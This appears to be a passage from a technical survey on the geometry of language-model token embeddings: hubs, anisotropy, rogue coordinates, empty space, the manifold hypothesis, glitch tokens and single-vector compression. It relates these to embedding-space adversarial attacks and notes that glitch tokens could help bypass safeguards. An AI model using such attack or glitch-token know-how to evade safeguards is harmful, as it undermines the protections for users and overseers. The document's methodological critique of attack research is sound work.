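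An attack with a low ratio can still fail after rounding. In the four-token model, rounding stopped the attack with (0.9, 0.1), whose ratio is only 0.1. Survival depends on the tolerance radius, the distance an optimized vector can move before it loses its effect. The geometry of the embedding table doesn't determine this radius.

Measuring the distances between token embeddings is feasible. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) computed the distance between every pair of tokens, and this step took almost all of the running time. For 128,256 tokens, the full distance matrix would take up about 130 gigabytes in double precision, but a program can compute it in blocks and keep only the distance from each token to its nearest neighbour.

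### A shared direction and a few large coordinates

Suppose every token embedding is the sum of a common vector $m$ and an individual part, with all the parts at right angles to $m$ and to each other. If the embeddings have equal length, the cosine between any two tokens is

$$\cos(e_j, e_k) = \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|e_k\|^2}$$

If $m$ supplies half of each embedding's squared length, every pair of embeddings has a cosine of 0.5, even though their individual parts are unrelated. An attack that starts from a real token and leaves $m$ unchanged would produce a vector that still has a substantial cosine with the whole vocabulary. A random vector without $m$ would have a cosine near zero, which would exaggerate how much it differs from real tokens.

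Subtracting the average embedding from the tokens and from $v$ removes the problem. Euclidean distances don't change when you subtract the same vector from everything, which is one advantage they have over cosines.

A single coordinate can do the same damage. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

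If the table with entries around 0.02 gains a 4,097th coordinate that equals 1 for every token, the average cosine between unrelated tokens becomes 1/(1 + 1.64) ≈ 0.38, entirely because of that coordinate. Since this coordinate is the same for every token, it raises all cosines together and hardly affects which token is nearest. A coordinate that averages zero but varies widely is worse, because it can decide the ranking while the average cosine looks normal. It can also dominate Euclidean distance.

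The simplest remedy that Timkey and van Schijndel test is standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. They also compare the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values. Standardization gives every coordinate the same weight, but the coordinates may not matter equally in the model, so the original distances are still worth reporting.

### Tokens that are close to almost everything

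Even with a good measure, the identity of the nearest token can be misleading, because in many high-dimensional datasets a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a huge number of others. $N_k(x)$ is the number of points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Its average is always $k$, but its largest value can be thousands of times higher.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, counted hubs among the token vectors of five models, with $k$ set to 10. The table gives the count for the biggest hub in each model. The second column gives the count when neighbours are ranked after scaling all vectors to the same length, which produces the same order as cosine.

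| Model | Biggest hub, Euclidean distance | Biggest hub, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75,630 | 9,633 |
| OPT-6.7B | 49,567 | 17,868 |
| OLMo-7B | 16,758 | 153 |
| Mistral-7B | 15,492 | 5,908 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 7,010 | 480 |

One Llama token is among the ten nearest neighbours of 59% of the vocabulary. In OPT, the biggest such hub is near almost all 50,272 tokens. Nielsen and colleagues describe most of the hubs as "junk": runs of code punctuation and line breaks, padding markers, and unused placeholders. They measured the output matrix and say only that they expect similar trends in the input table, so the exact counts may not carry over.

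Their explanation is that distances in high dimensions tend to bunch together. Among 10,000 distances between random points in 300 dimensions, most were around 25 and none was below 20. When all distances are nearly equal, a point slightly closer to the centre than the rest becomes a hub, the nearest neighbour of many other points. This can't be the whole explanation, because hubs also appeared in Llama, Mistral and OLMo, where distances didn't bunch in this way.

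The scale calculation shows that a small difference in length can make a token a hub. For a random vector of length 1.28, the best-aligned ordinary token was 1.75 away. A token 10% shorter than the others, at a right angle to the vector, is 1.72 away and so becomes the nearest neighbour. It would also be nearest to most other random vectors. The drop in the second column fits this account, since scaling removes the differences in length, though hubs remain in every model.

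If an optimized vector rounds to a strange piece of punctuation, the attack may have found nothing special about that token. Rounding a batch of random vectors of the same norm would show whether they round to it too.

A study that claims its optimized vectors are near to or far from real text should report:

- the norms of the optimized vectors, next to the range of norms in the embedding table;
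- the nearest-neighbour distance divided by token spacing, with its spread over vectors as well as the average;
- the cosine with the nearest token, before and after subtracting the average embedding;
- the same figures for the starting vectors and for random vectors of matching length;
- the nearest tokens themselves, by both measures, and how often each is a neighbour of other tokens;
- any rows it left out of the table, since reserved or barely trained tokens can distort both the spacing and the list of neighbours.

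## Whether token embeddings crowd into a narrow cone

Papers often describe token embeddings as lying in a narrow cone, all pointing roughly the same way from the origin. If they do, most directions contain no tokens, and an embedding attack could leave the region of real text just by turning a vector away from the cone. The usual source for this claim is *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019), which found the cone in models that use a single embedding table for both input and output. Many current models use separate tables.

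### Two measures of anisotropy

Anisotropy means that vectors are spread unevenly over directions. Researchers mostly measure it by the average cosine between random pairs. Let $u_k = e_k/\|e_k\|$ be the embedding of token $k$ rescaled to length 1, and $\bar{u}$ the average of these vectors over all $V$ tokens. Then the average cosine is

$$A = \frac{1}{V^2}\sum_{j,k} u_j \cdot u_k = \|\bar{u}\|^2$$

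The sum includes each token paired with itself, but this has little effect when the vocabulary is large. A high average cosine therefore always means that the rescaled vectors share a direction. The value of $A$ also gives the width of the cone, because the average cosine between a token and the direction of $\bar{u}$ is $\sqrt{A}$. If $A$ is 0.9, tokens typically lie about 18 degrees from the centre of the cone. If $A$ is 0.01, they lie about 84 degrees from it, so they barely form a cone.

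The average cosine can miss other kinds of unevenness. If tokens were spread evenly around a circle in a 4,096-dimensional space, their average cosine would be zero, yet they would occupy only two dimensions. The spectrum of the table reveals this. The matrix $\frac{1}{V}\sum_k u_k u_k^{\top}$ has $d$ eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, and each gives the share of squared length along one of $d$ perpendicular directions. The effective number of directions is

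$$K = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs. For the circle, $K$ is 2. For random directions it is close to $d$, provided the vocabulary is much larger than $d$. Huang, Huang and colleagues, in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, use the spectrum as a training target and make the singular values of the output matrix fall off slowly.

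Subtracting the average embedding from every token makes the vectors sum to zero, so their inner products cancel. If the centred vectors have similar lengths, their average cosine is then about zero, however they are distributed. A low average cosine after centring is therefore not evidence that the tokens are evenly spread, but a high $K$ would be.

### How the softmax loss pushes rare tokens together

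The model scores token $k$ by multiplying its final hidden state $h$ by that token's vector $w_k$ in the output matrix. If $p_k$ is the probability the softmax assigns to the token and $y$ is the correct next token, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \begin{cases} (p_k - 1)\,h & \text{if } k = y \\ p_k\,h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent therefore moves the correct token's vector towards the current hidden state $h$, and moves every other token's vector away from $h$ in proportion to that token's probability. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates move its vector away from the current hidden state. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) attributes the clustering of rare tokens to these updates, which do not depend on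 what the tokens mean.

Suppose the hidden states alternate between (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and two rare tokens start at (0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, −0.3), with a cosine similarity of −0.8. The vertical parts of the pushes cancel and the horizontal parts add up. Once the total push reaches (−2, 0), the tokens are at (−1.9, 0.3) and (−1.9, −0.3), and their cosine similarity is 0.95. If the hidden states averaged zero, most of the pushes would cancel and the tokens would stay apart.

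This explains why rare tokens drift together, but not why the whole table drifts. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for all output vectors add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore cannot move the average vector, and if rare tokens drift one way, the others must drift the opposite way. But developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. This makes the steps for rare tokens larger relative to frequent ones, so the average can move. The softmax loss doesn't counteract this, because adding the same vector $c$ to every output vector adds $c \cdot h$ to every score and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

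*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that freezing the vectors of rare tokens during training eased degeneration across the entire embedding table, which supports the view that rare tokens contribute to it. Gao and colleagues had instead proposed penalizing high cosines between embeddings. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues prove that this penalty is insufficient because degeneration remains likely under certain conditions.

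Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, described a common drift of all representations in one direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, report that Biś and colleagues obtained nearly perfect isotropy by subtracting the average representation. Subtracting the average almost guarantees that result when isotropy is measured by average cosine, so the result is informative only if another measure shows it too.

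Word embeddings had shared components before transformers. Mu and Viswanath (2017) found in *All-but-the-Top* that vectors from word2vec and GloVe, two earlier methods that give each word a single fixed vector, had a large common mean and a few dominating directions. Removing both improved results on word similarity, analogies and text classification. The dominating directions suggest that subtracting the mean alone does not always spread a table's embeddings evenly across directions.

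### Input tables, output tables and hidden states

Papers use the word "cone" to describe vectors in the input embedding table, the output matrix and the hidden states deeper in the model. Only the input table determines where real tokens lie among the vectors an attacker can feed in.

In a model with tied tables, one matrix both supplies the input embeddings and scores the next token. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, BERT and Google's Gemma among the models that tie their tables, and Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters among those that don't. Tying mainly helps small models, where the tables make up a larger share of the parameters. In Pythia, a family of open research models, the two tables hold 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model but only 9% in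 the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

The softmax mechanism acts on the output vectors, so it changes the input embeddings directly only if the model ties its input and output embeddings. In an untied model, a token's input embedding gets a gradient from the loss only when that token appears in the input. The output vectors can still influence it indirectly, through the hidden states.

Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of the open model OLMo-1B. Because separately trained models use different coordinate systems, they first fitted a linear map between the tables. After this alignment, the tied embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.53 with its input embeddings. During the first 1,000 steps of a tied run, about 70% of the gradient on the shared table came from the output side.

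They also tested whether this imbalance causes the resemblance by multiplying the input side's gradients by five. The match with untied input embeddings rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and the match with output vectors fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction but very small, and each setting had only one run.

Untied input embeddings move during training, even for rare tokens. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, tracked embeddings across training checkpoints of Pythia, which is untied, and SmolLM2, a small model family that is tied. After the early phase of training, rare tokens strayed further from their own average position than frequent ones did, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance. This doesn't show that rare tokens move in a common direction.

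The idea of a narrow cone comes in large part from measurements of hidden states. As Timkey and van Schijndel recount, Ethayarajh (2019) measured average cosine similarity layer by layer and found that the vectors for almost any two words point in nearly the same direction in GPT-2's final layer. Those vectors have passed through all of the model's attention and feed-forward layers, so the result is weak evidence about the token embedding table.

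### Inherent, a few coordinates or a shared mean?

Godey and colleagues argue that anisotropy may be inherent to transformers. If rare tokens were the only cause, models that read characters or bytes should show little of it. They measured hidden states on Wikipedia text, and every character-level model they tested was markedly anisotropic in at least one layer. In three speech models, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Results for vision transformers were mixed, and one appeared isotropic in every layer.

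They also fed randomly initialized embeddings into an untrained transformer block. The output had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the input, whether or not they had added a common vector to the embeddings. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), a later version of the study, takes the same position. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the architecture contributes to anisotropy in hidden states. It doesn't show that trained input embedding tables form a cone, because the lookup happens before any attention step.

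Their evidence against a common drift is weaker. They tested whether the average cosine rises with the length of the average hidden state, and in several models found no significant correlation. But the average cosine is the squared length of the average hidden state after each one is rescaled to length 1, so a high value always implies a shared direction. The correlation can disappear just because hidden states are longer in some layers than in others. The disagreement is about what causes the shared direction.

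Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine similarity into each coordinate's contribution and found that a few "rogue" coordinates accounted for most of it. In GPT-2's final layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97% of it. In the eleventh layer of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate supplied over 99%. When they set these coordinates to zero, they found that the coordinates did not dominate the models' predictions in the same way.

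This result also applies mostly to hidden states. At the input layer, removing the top five coordinates left more than 99% of the variation in cosines in GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, and 77% in RoBERTa. In BERT's eleventh layer, removing just one coordinate left only 5%.

A few dominant coordinates and a shared mean are compatible explanations for the narrow cone. A coordinate with a large value for every token contributes to a shared mean along that axis, so subtracting the mean leaves only the variation between tokens.

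### Six recent models and an outlier

In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) directly measured the input tables of six recent models. The angles in the last column are calculated from his average cosines, $A$, as $\arccos\sqrt{A}$.

| Model | Tables | Length of average embedding | Average cosine | Angle from shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | Tied | 2.18 | 0.45 | 48° |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tied | 0.35 | 0.13 | 69° |
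| Gemma-3-1B | Tied | 0.26 | 0.06 | 76° |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Listed as tied | 21.99 | 0.05 | 77° |
| Qwen3-32B | Untied | 0.19 | 0.02 | 82° |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Untied | 0.25 | 0.01 | 84° |

Only SmolLM2's token embeddings form anything like a cone. The cone is wide, but in hundreds of dimensions even a wide cone covers a tiny share of all directions. Shravan attributes the cone to the model's small size and limited training. Training length can't be the whole explanation, because by his figures SmolLM2 and Gemma-3-1B were both trained on 2 trillion tokens.

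He singles out GPT-OSS-120B as having about 60 times more anisotropy than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. He compares them by the length of the average embedding, which depends on the scale of the embedding table. If the embeddings within each table have similar lengths, his two columns imply a typical length of about 98 for GPT-OSS and about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B. The difference is therefore mostly one of scale, and GPT-OSS has a smaller shared component than Llama relative to the scale of its table.

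### Dozens of models in two groups

*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) computed the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in each of 45 models. It summarizes each distribution by $\varepsilon = \mu + 2\sigma$, a rough upper limit for the cosine between unrelated tokens. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.03. Fourteen models had an $\varepsilon$ above 0.2, and the other 31 had one below 0.1.

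Since $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ is at least $\varepsilon^2/5$, each value of $\varepsilon$ also limits the effective number of directions to $K \le 5/\varepsilon^2$. The last column gives this limit for several models.

| Model | Coordinates | $\varepsilon$ | $K$ at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.398 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.282 | 63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2,880 | 0.230 | 95 |
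| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 0.208 | 115 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.070 | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 1,200 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.060 | 1,400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 1,600 |

The low group is nearly orthogonal but not evenly spread. A table of 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a $K$ of about 3,600, three times the limit for Llama 2 7B. Clusters of variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" can't explain the shortfall, because they account for far too few of the pairs.

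Guha describes the high group as models whose average cosine is far from zero. If Shravan's average of 0.05 is right, GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit that description, and the standard deviation of its cosines must be about 0.09, roughly five times what random directions would give. Cosines would vary this widely around a small average if tokens formed several large groups pointing in different directions. Subtracting the mean would do little to reduce that variation.

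Nearly all models in the high group have tied tables, which fits the softmax mechanism. The tied Qwen3 4B has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.208, compared with 0.060 for the untied Qwen3 8B. The number of coordinates doesn't explain the split, since the untied Qwen3 30B-A3B has as many as Llama 3.2 1B but an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.065. Lopardo and colleagues report that Machina and Mercer (2024) also found the untied Pythia models less anisotropic than tied ones.

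Tying does not guarantee a high value, though. The Gemma 3 models are tied, yet their $\varepsilon$ falls from 0.416 at 270 million parameters to 0.202 at 1 billion, 0.086 at 12 billion and 0.074 at 27 billion. A high value doesn't seem to require tying either, because Guha mentions untied models in the high group. These are most likely the two GPT-OSS models, since the others come from families that usually tie their tables at those sizes. If so, Shravan's "tied" label for GPT-OSS is wrong. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tying, because the models also differ in size, data or training.

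### Which models the claim fits

A narrow cone poorly describes the token embeddings of most large untied models. It does not fit Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two of the models in the 2024 attack study by Schwinn and colleagues, or Llama 3 8B. Among the models measured here, it fits SmolLM2-135M loosely and Llama 3.2 1B weakly. Gemma 7B may have a very narrow cone, but its $\varepsilon$ alone can't distinguish a high average cosine from a wide spread.

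Because of this difference, the same cosine can mean different things in attacks on different models. Suppose an optimized vector has a cosine of 0.3 with its nearest token. In Gemma 2 9B, which *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* attacked, unrelated tokens can be that similar. In Llama 2 7B, 0.3 is more than four times Guha's limit for unrelated tokens, so it would be a sign of a real relation.

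The token embeddings of Llama 2 7B don't form a narrow cone, so an embedding attack can't leave one. The attack's vectors may still end up far from every token, because 32,000 points spread over thousands of dimensions leave a lot of empty space between them.

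## How much of the space the vocabulary occupies

A vocabulary leaves almost all of its embedding space empty, whether or not its tokens form a cone. This emptiness is easy to calculate, but its implications for an attack are harder to determine, partly because "the space of real tokens" can refer to several different regions.

### The share of directions near a token

In a plane, the directions within 60 degrees of a given direction make up a third of the circle. In three dimensions, they make up a quarter of the sphere, and the share keeps shrinking as the number of dimensions grows.

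Take a solid ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that points the same way as some token's embedding. The share of directions within 60 degrees of $u$ equals the share of the ball's volume that lies within 60 degrees of $u$. Any point $x$ in that part of the ball has a length $r \le 1$ and satisfies $x \cdot u \ge r/2$, so

$$\left\|x - \tfrac{1}{2}u\right\|^2 = r^2 - x \cdot u + \tfrac{1}{4} \;\le\; r^2 - \tfrac{r}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} \;\le\; \tfrac{3}{4}$$

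All these points therefore fit into a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{3/4}$ around $u/2$. Volume grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so for $d = 4096$ the share is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{d/2} = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{2048} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-256}$$

The neighbourhood of a single token covers less than 1 in $10^{255}$ of the space. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, and together their neighbourhoods cover at most about 1 in $10^{250}$. This limit holds however the tokens are arranged. If they crowd together, their neighbourhoods overlap and cover even less.

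The choice of 60 degrees is arbitrary. For any angle $\theta$ between 45 and 90 degrees, the same argument gives a limit of $(\sin\theta)^d$.

| Within this angle of a token | One token covers at most | 128,256 tokens cover at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 in $10^{255}$ | 1 in $10^{250}$ |
| 80° | 1 in $10^{27}$ | 1 in $10^{22}$ |
| 85° | 1 in 6 million | 2% |
| 86° | 1 in 22,000 | No limit |

At most 2% of directions lie within 85 degrees of a token, but at 86 degrees the calculation no longer sets a limit. This fits the earlier estimate that a random vector's best-aligned token is about 86 degrees away.

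These numbers are for a vector chosen at random, which is not how attackers choose theirs. The attack by Schwinn and colleagues starts at a token's embedding and moves in small steps, so it could stay within a few degrees of that token however empty the rest of the space is. The calculation also gives the same result for every model with this vocabulary size and number of coordinates, including models that resist embedding attacks.

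### How many more directions would fit

Another way to measure unused room is to count directions. Guha estimates how many would fit into the embedding space of Llama 2 7B if no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.0645, his limit for unrelated tokens. To see how tightly vectors can pack, he used gradient descent to push sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors apart in spaces of up to 4,096 dimensions, then fitted a formula to the results. The formula gives about 40 million directions, compared with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

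The 40 million estimate is very uncertain. A simpler version of the formula, which fits his data almost as well, gives about 2.2 billion, and both versions extrapolate far beyond the 32,000 vectors he tried. The comparison with the vocabulary is also loose. The formula requires every pair to stay below the limit, but the limit is only two standard deviations above the average cosine. If the cosines follow a bell curve, about 2% of real token pairs exceed it, or about 12 million pairs for 32,000 tokens.

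The space probably still has room for far more directions than the vocabulary uses, but the model may use many of them for something else. Guha hypothesizes that the token embeddings share the available directions with the output vectors and with the features the model computes in later layers. If so, an optimized vector that points away from every token may still point along a direction that later layers respond to.

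### Points, cells, hull and span

A table of embeddings defines at least four regions, and claims about "unused space" can concern any of them.

The token embeddings themselves are isolated points, which almost any vector misses.

Each token has a cell, the set of vectors closer to that token than to any other. Every vector has a nearest token, apart from ties on the borders, so the cells fill the whole space. Rounding an optimized vector therefore always returns a token, even if the vector doesn't resemble any of them.

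The convex hull is the set of weighted averages of token embeddings, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. An attacker who optimizes such weights instead of coordinates stays inside it automatically. The hull contains the midpoint between " poem" and " rain", which is no token, but its volume is minute. Suppose the longest embedding has length $R$, and let $y$ be a weighted average of tokens. Then $y \cdot y$ is the same weighted average of the numbers $y \cdot e_k$, so at least one token satisfies $y \cdot e_k \ge y \cdot y$. That puts $y$ inside the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $e_k$:

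$$\left\|y - \tfrac{1}{2}e_k\right\|^2 = y \cdot y - y \cdot e_k + \tfrac{1}{4}\|e_k\|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{4}\|e_k\|^2$$

The hull therefore fits inside $V$ balls with radii of at most $R/2$. Together these take up at most $V/2^d$ of the volume of the ball of radius $R$ around the origin. For $V = 128{,}256$ tokens and $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, that fraction is less than 1 in $10^{1227}$.

The convex hull of the token embeddings is also easy to leave. If all embeddings have the same length, every token is a corner of the hull, and a step from a token leaves the hull whenever it has a positive component along that token's embedding. Half of all possible directions for the first step meet this condition.

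The linear span of the token embeddings includes all their weighted sums, even those with negative or very large weights. If 4,096 of the embeddings are linearly independent, they span the entire 4,096-dimensional space. A trained table with far more tokens than coordinates almost certainly meets this condition, unless its developers built it from a narrower matrix. Every optimized vector is then a weighted sum of token embeddings, but that doesn't mean it corresponds to any text.

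| Claim about an embedding attack | Region it concerns | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Its vectors match no token | Points | Almost always |
| Its vectors have a nearest token | Cells | Always |
| It leaves the area between the tokens | Convex hull | Plausible, but someone has to check |
| It uses dimensions that no token uses | Linear span | Almost never |
| It leaves the token manifold | None of the four | Only if there is such a manifold |

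A more reasonable version of the claim about dimensions is that token embeddings may vary very little along some directions, even though they span the whole space, and an attack could move mostly along those directions. Checking this requires the spectrum of the embedding table, which measures how much the embeddings vary along each direction, rather than its span.

Knowing which region a vector lies in is not enough to tell whether text can have the same effect. In the four-token model, the hull is a square with the tokens at its corners. The vector (0.9, 0.1) lies on the square's edge and (2, 1) lies well outside it, but text could reproduce only the state that (2, 1) produces.

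### Whether there is a manifold to leave

A manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension. A curled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional manifold in a three-dimensional room, and a speck of dust in the air next to it is off the manifold. To call an embedding "off the manifold" is to assume that real tokens lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends enough, so the assumption that token embeddings lie on a smooth surface is meaningful only with a limit on curvature. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, by Robinson, Dey and Chiang, tests the assumption with such a limit. On a smooth $n$-dimensional surface, the number of tokens within a distance $r$ of a given token should grow roughly like $r^n$, so a log-log plot of the count against $r$ should be roughly a straight line with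 slope $n$. For the token "#" in GPT-2, they found a slope of about 53, which means that increasing the radius by 1% increases the number of neighbours by about 69%.

The null hypothesis for each token is that its neighbourhood is a smooth manifold, and a significant change of slope counts against it. The paper also tests a looser structure, a fibre bundle, whose slope may fall as the radius grows but may not rise. For example, a narrow strip looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. The table gives the number of tokens for which the test rejects each hypothesis at a significance level of 0.001. The fibre-bundle column adds up the rejections at small and large radii.

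| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The counts for the manifold test look unimpressive because, even if every neighbourhood were smooth, a well-calibrated test at this level would reject about 50 tokens in each of the larger vocabularies and 32 in each of the smaller ones. The paper says that its p-values account for multiple testing, but if the correction doesn't cover the whole vocabulary, most of these rejections could be chance. Dividing a 5% threshold by the number of tokens, the strictest usual correction, would leave two rejected tokens in GPT-2, three in Llemma and one in each of the others. One such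 token is enough to reject smoothness for the whole table, but it wouldn't be evidence that irregular tokens are common.

The varying dimension is better evidence. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in Mistral 7B the middle half of the small-radius dimension estimates ranges from 9 to 220. Some of this spread is probably error, because estimates based on only a few neighbours are noisy.

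A rejection can also mean that the surface exists but bends more sharply than the test allows. Failure to reject the hypothesis at a token is not evidence for a manifold. Robinson and his colleagues acknowledge that they set the range of radii by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. They predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but they base this on a theorem about generic transformers and on the geometry, not on measured responses. Many of the tokens they flag are ordinary words, such as " affect" and " monitor".

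It is therefore premature to call an adversarial embedding "off the manifold", since the tokens may not lie on a smooth surface at all. The embedding's distance to the nearest token, divided by token spacing, is well defined either way. Even if the tokens did lie on a smooth surface, nearly all of its points would match no token.

### Real tokens with abnormal embeddings

The embedding table itself contains some strange vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models fail in odd ways. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), explains that they found these tokens while clustering token embeddings. The same peculiar strings kept appearing close to the cluster centres, and these turned out to be the tokens closest to the average of all the embeddings.

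In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.063 from the average embedding, while the mean distance for all tokens is 1.003. Other "glitch tokens" lie equally close to the average, so any two of them are at most about 0.13 apart. In the largest GPT-2 model, however, the glitch tokens are among the furthest from the average.

Rumbelow and Watkins then gave the models three examples of a string followed by its repetition, and asked them to repeat a fourth string. GPT-J repeated all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 glitch tokens. The largest GPT-2 repeated 43 of the 85. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that being close to the average embedding might make a token harder to repeat, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two models and includes one exception to the pattern.

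*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains where such tokens come from. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a different and smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's data, such as a prolific forum user's name, gets its own token, but the model rarely or never sees it in training. If the input and output tables are separate, the token's input embedding receives no gradient, so it stays at its low starting value or, if training includes weight decay, shrinks towards zero. If the tables are tied, the softmax loss pushes unused tokens in a common direction. That would explain where the glitch tokens lie in the largest GPT-2, but the smallest GPT-2 also has tied tables, and its glitch tokens lie close to the average.

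Land and Bartolo use these traces to find under-trained tokens. They look for the shortest input embeddings when a model has separate input and output tables, and for output vectors that resemble those of known unused tokens when the tables are tied. They then take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and prompt the model to repeat each token. They count a token as confirmed if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

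| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 637 | 53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 |

Typically 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary is under-trained in this sense. The shortcut seems to miss few of these tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 191 when they tested nearly the whole vocabulary of the open model OLMo, compared with 175 when they tested only the suspicious 2%.

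Later detection methods look for other symptoms of glitch tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these tokens tend to cluster in embedding space. Its detector searches for the clusters, but found only 63% of the tokens on average. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports that the tokens produce abnormal attention patterns and feed-forward activations, and partly repairs the behaviour by adjusting activations in the middle layers. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), a newer method called GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next prediction most uncertain.

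Text can produce a glitch token's embedding exactly, even though the model was barely trained on that token. Llama 3 normalizes its inputs, so even an embedding with a very small norm reaches the first attention step at full strength, and its direction may be little more than a remnant of random initialization. Land and Bartolo mention that attackers could use such tokens to get around a model's safeguards. Text can therefore produce poorly trained inputs, at least at a few hundred points in the embedding space.

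They also found tokens that no text produces. The tokenizer that OLMo uses has over 200 of these, made of spaces and line breaks.

### A whole text in one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, found that a model can respond very precisely to vectors far from any token, even though training never used them. They put a soft prompt of one vector in front of a text and trained the vector until the model predicted the text token by token.

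With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could predict more than 99% of the tokens in texts of up to 1,568 tokens, given the correct tokens before each one. The limit was the same for book passages, which the model might have memorized, and for fan fiction published after the model was finished. It was 792 tokens for random sequences of words, where knowledge of language hardly helps. Smaller models had lower limits for book text: 512 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B and 80 for Pythia-160M.

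Simple arithmetic shows why this is possible. An input vector of Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, they hold 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits, so the vector could in principle specify

$$\frac{2{,}048 \times 16}{\log_2 128{,}256} \approx 1{,}931 \text{ tokens}$$

The larger Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per vector, so its limit is twice as high, about 3,860 tokens. The model can predict many words from context without the vector. On the book passages, the vector added about 1,094 correct tokens to those. By Kuratov and colleagues' measure, the vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty, or 7% of the 65,536 bits it could hold. The method doesn't save disk space, because the vector takes up more room than the raw text.

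Even so, 4,900 bits is almost 290 times what a single token can convey. If a model always picks its most probable next token, 128,256 possible tokens in one position can lead to at most 128,256 different outputs. An optimized vector in the same position can apparently produce far more. If the method works for random word sequences in general, and not just for those tested, most of these outputs would need a text prompt of at least a few hundred tokens, though counting doesn't rule out that such prompts exist.

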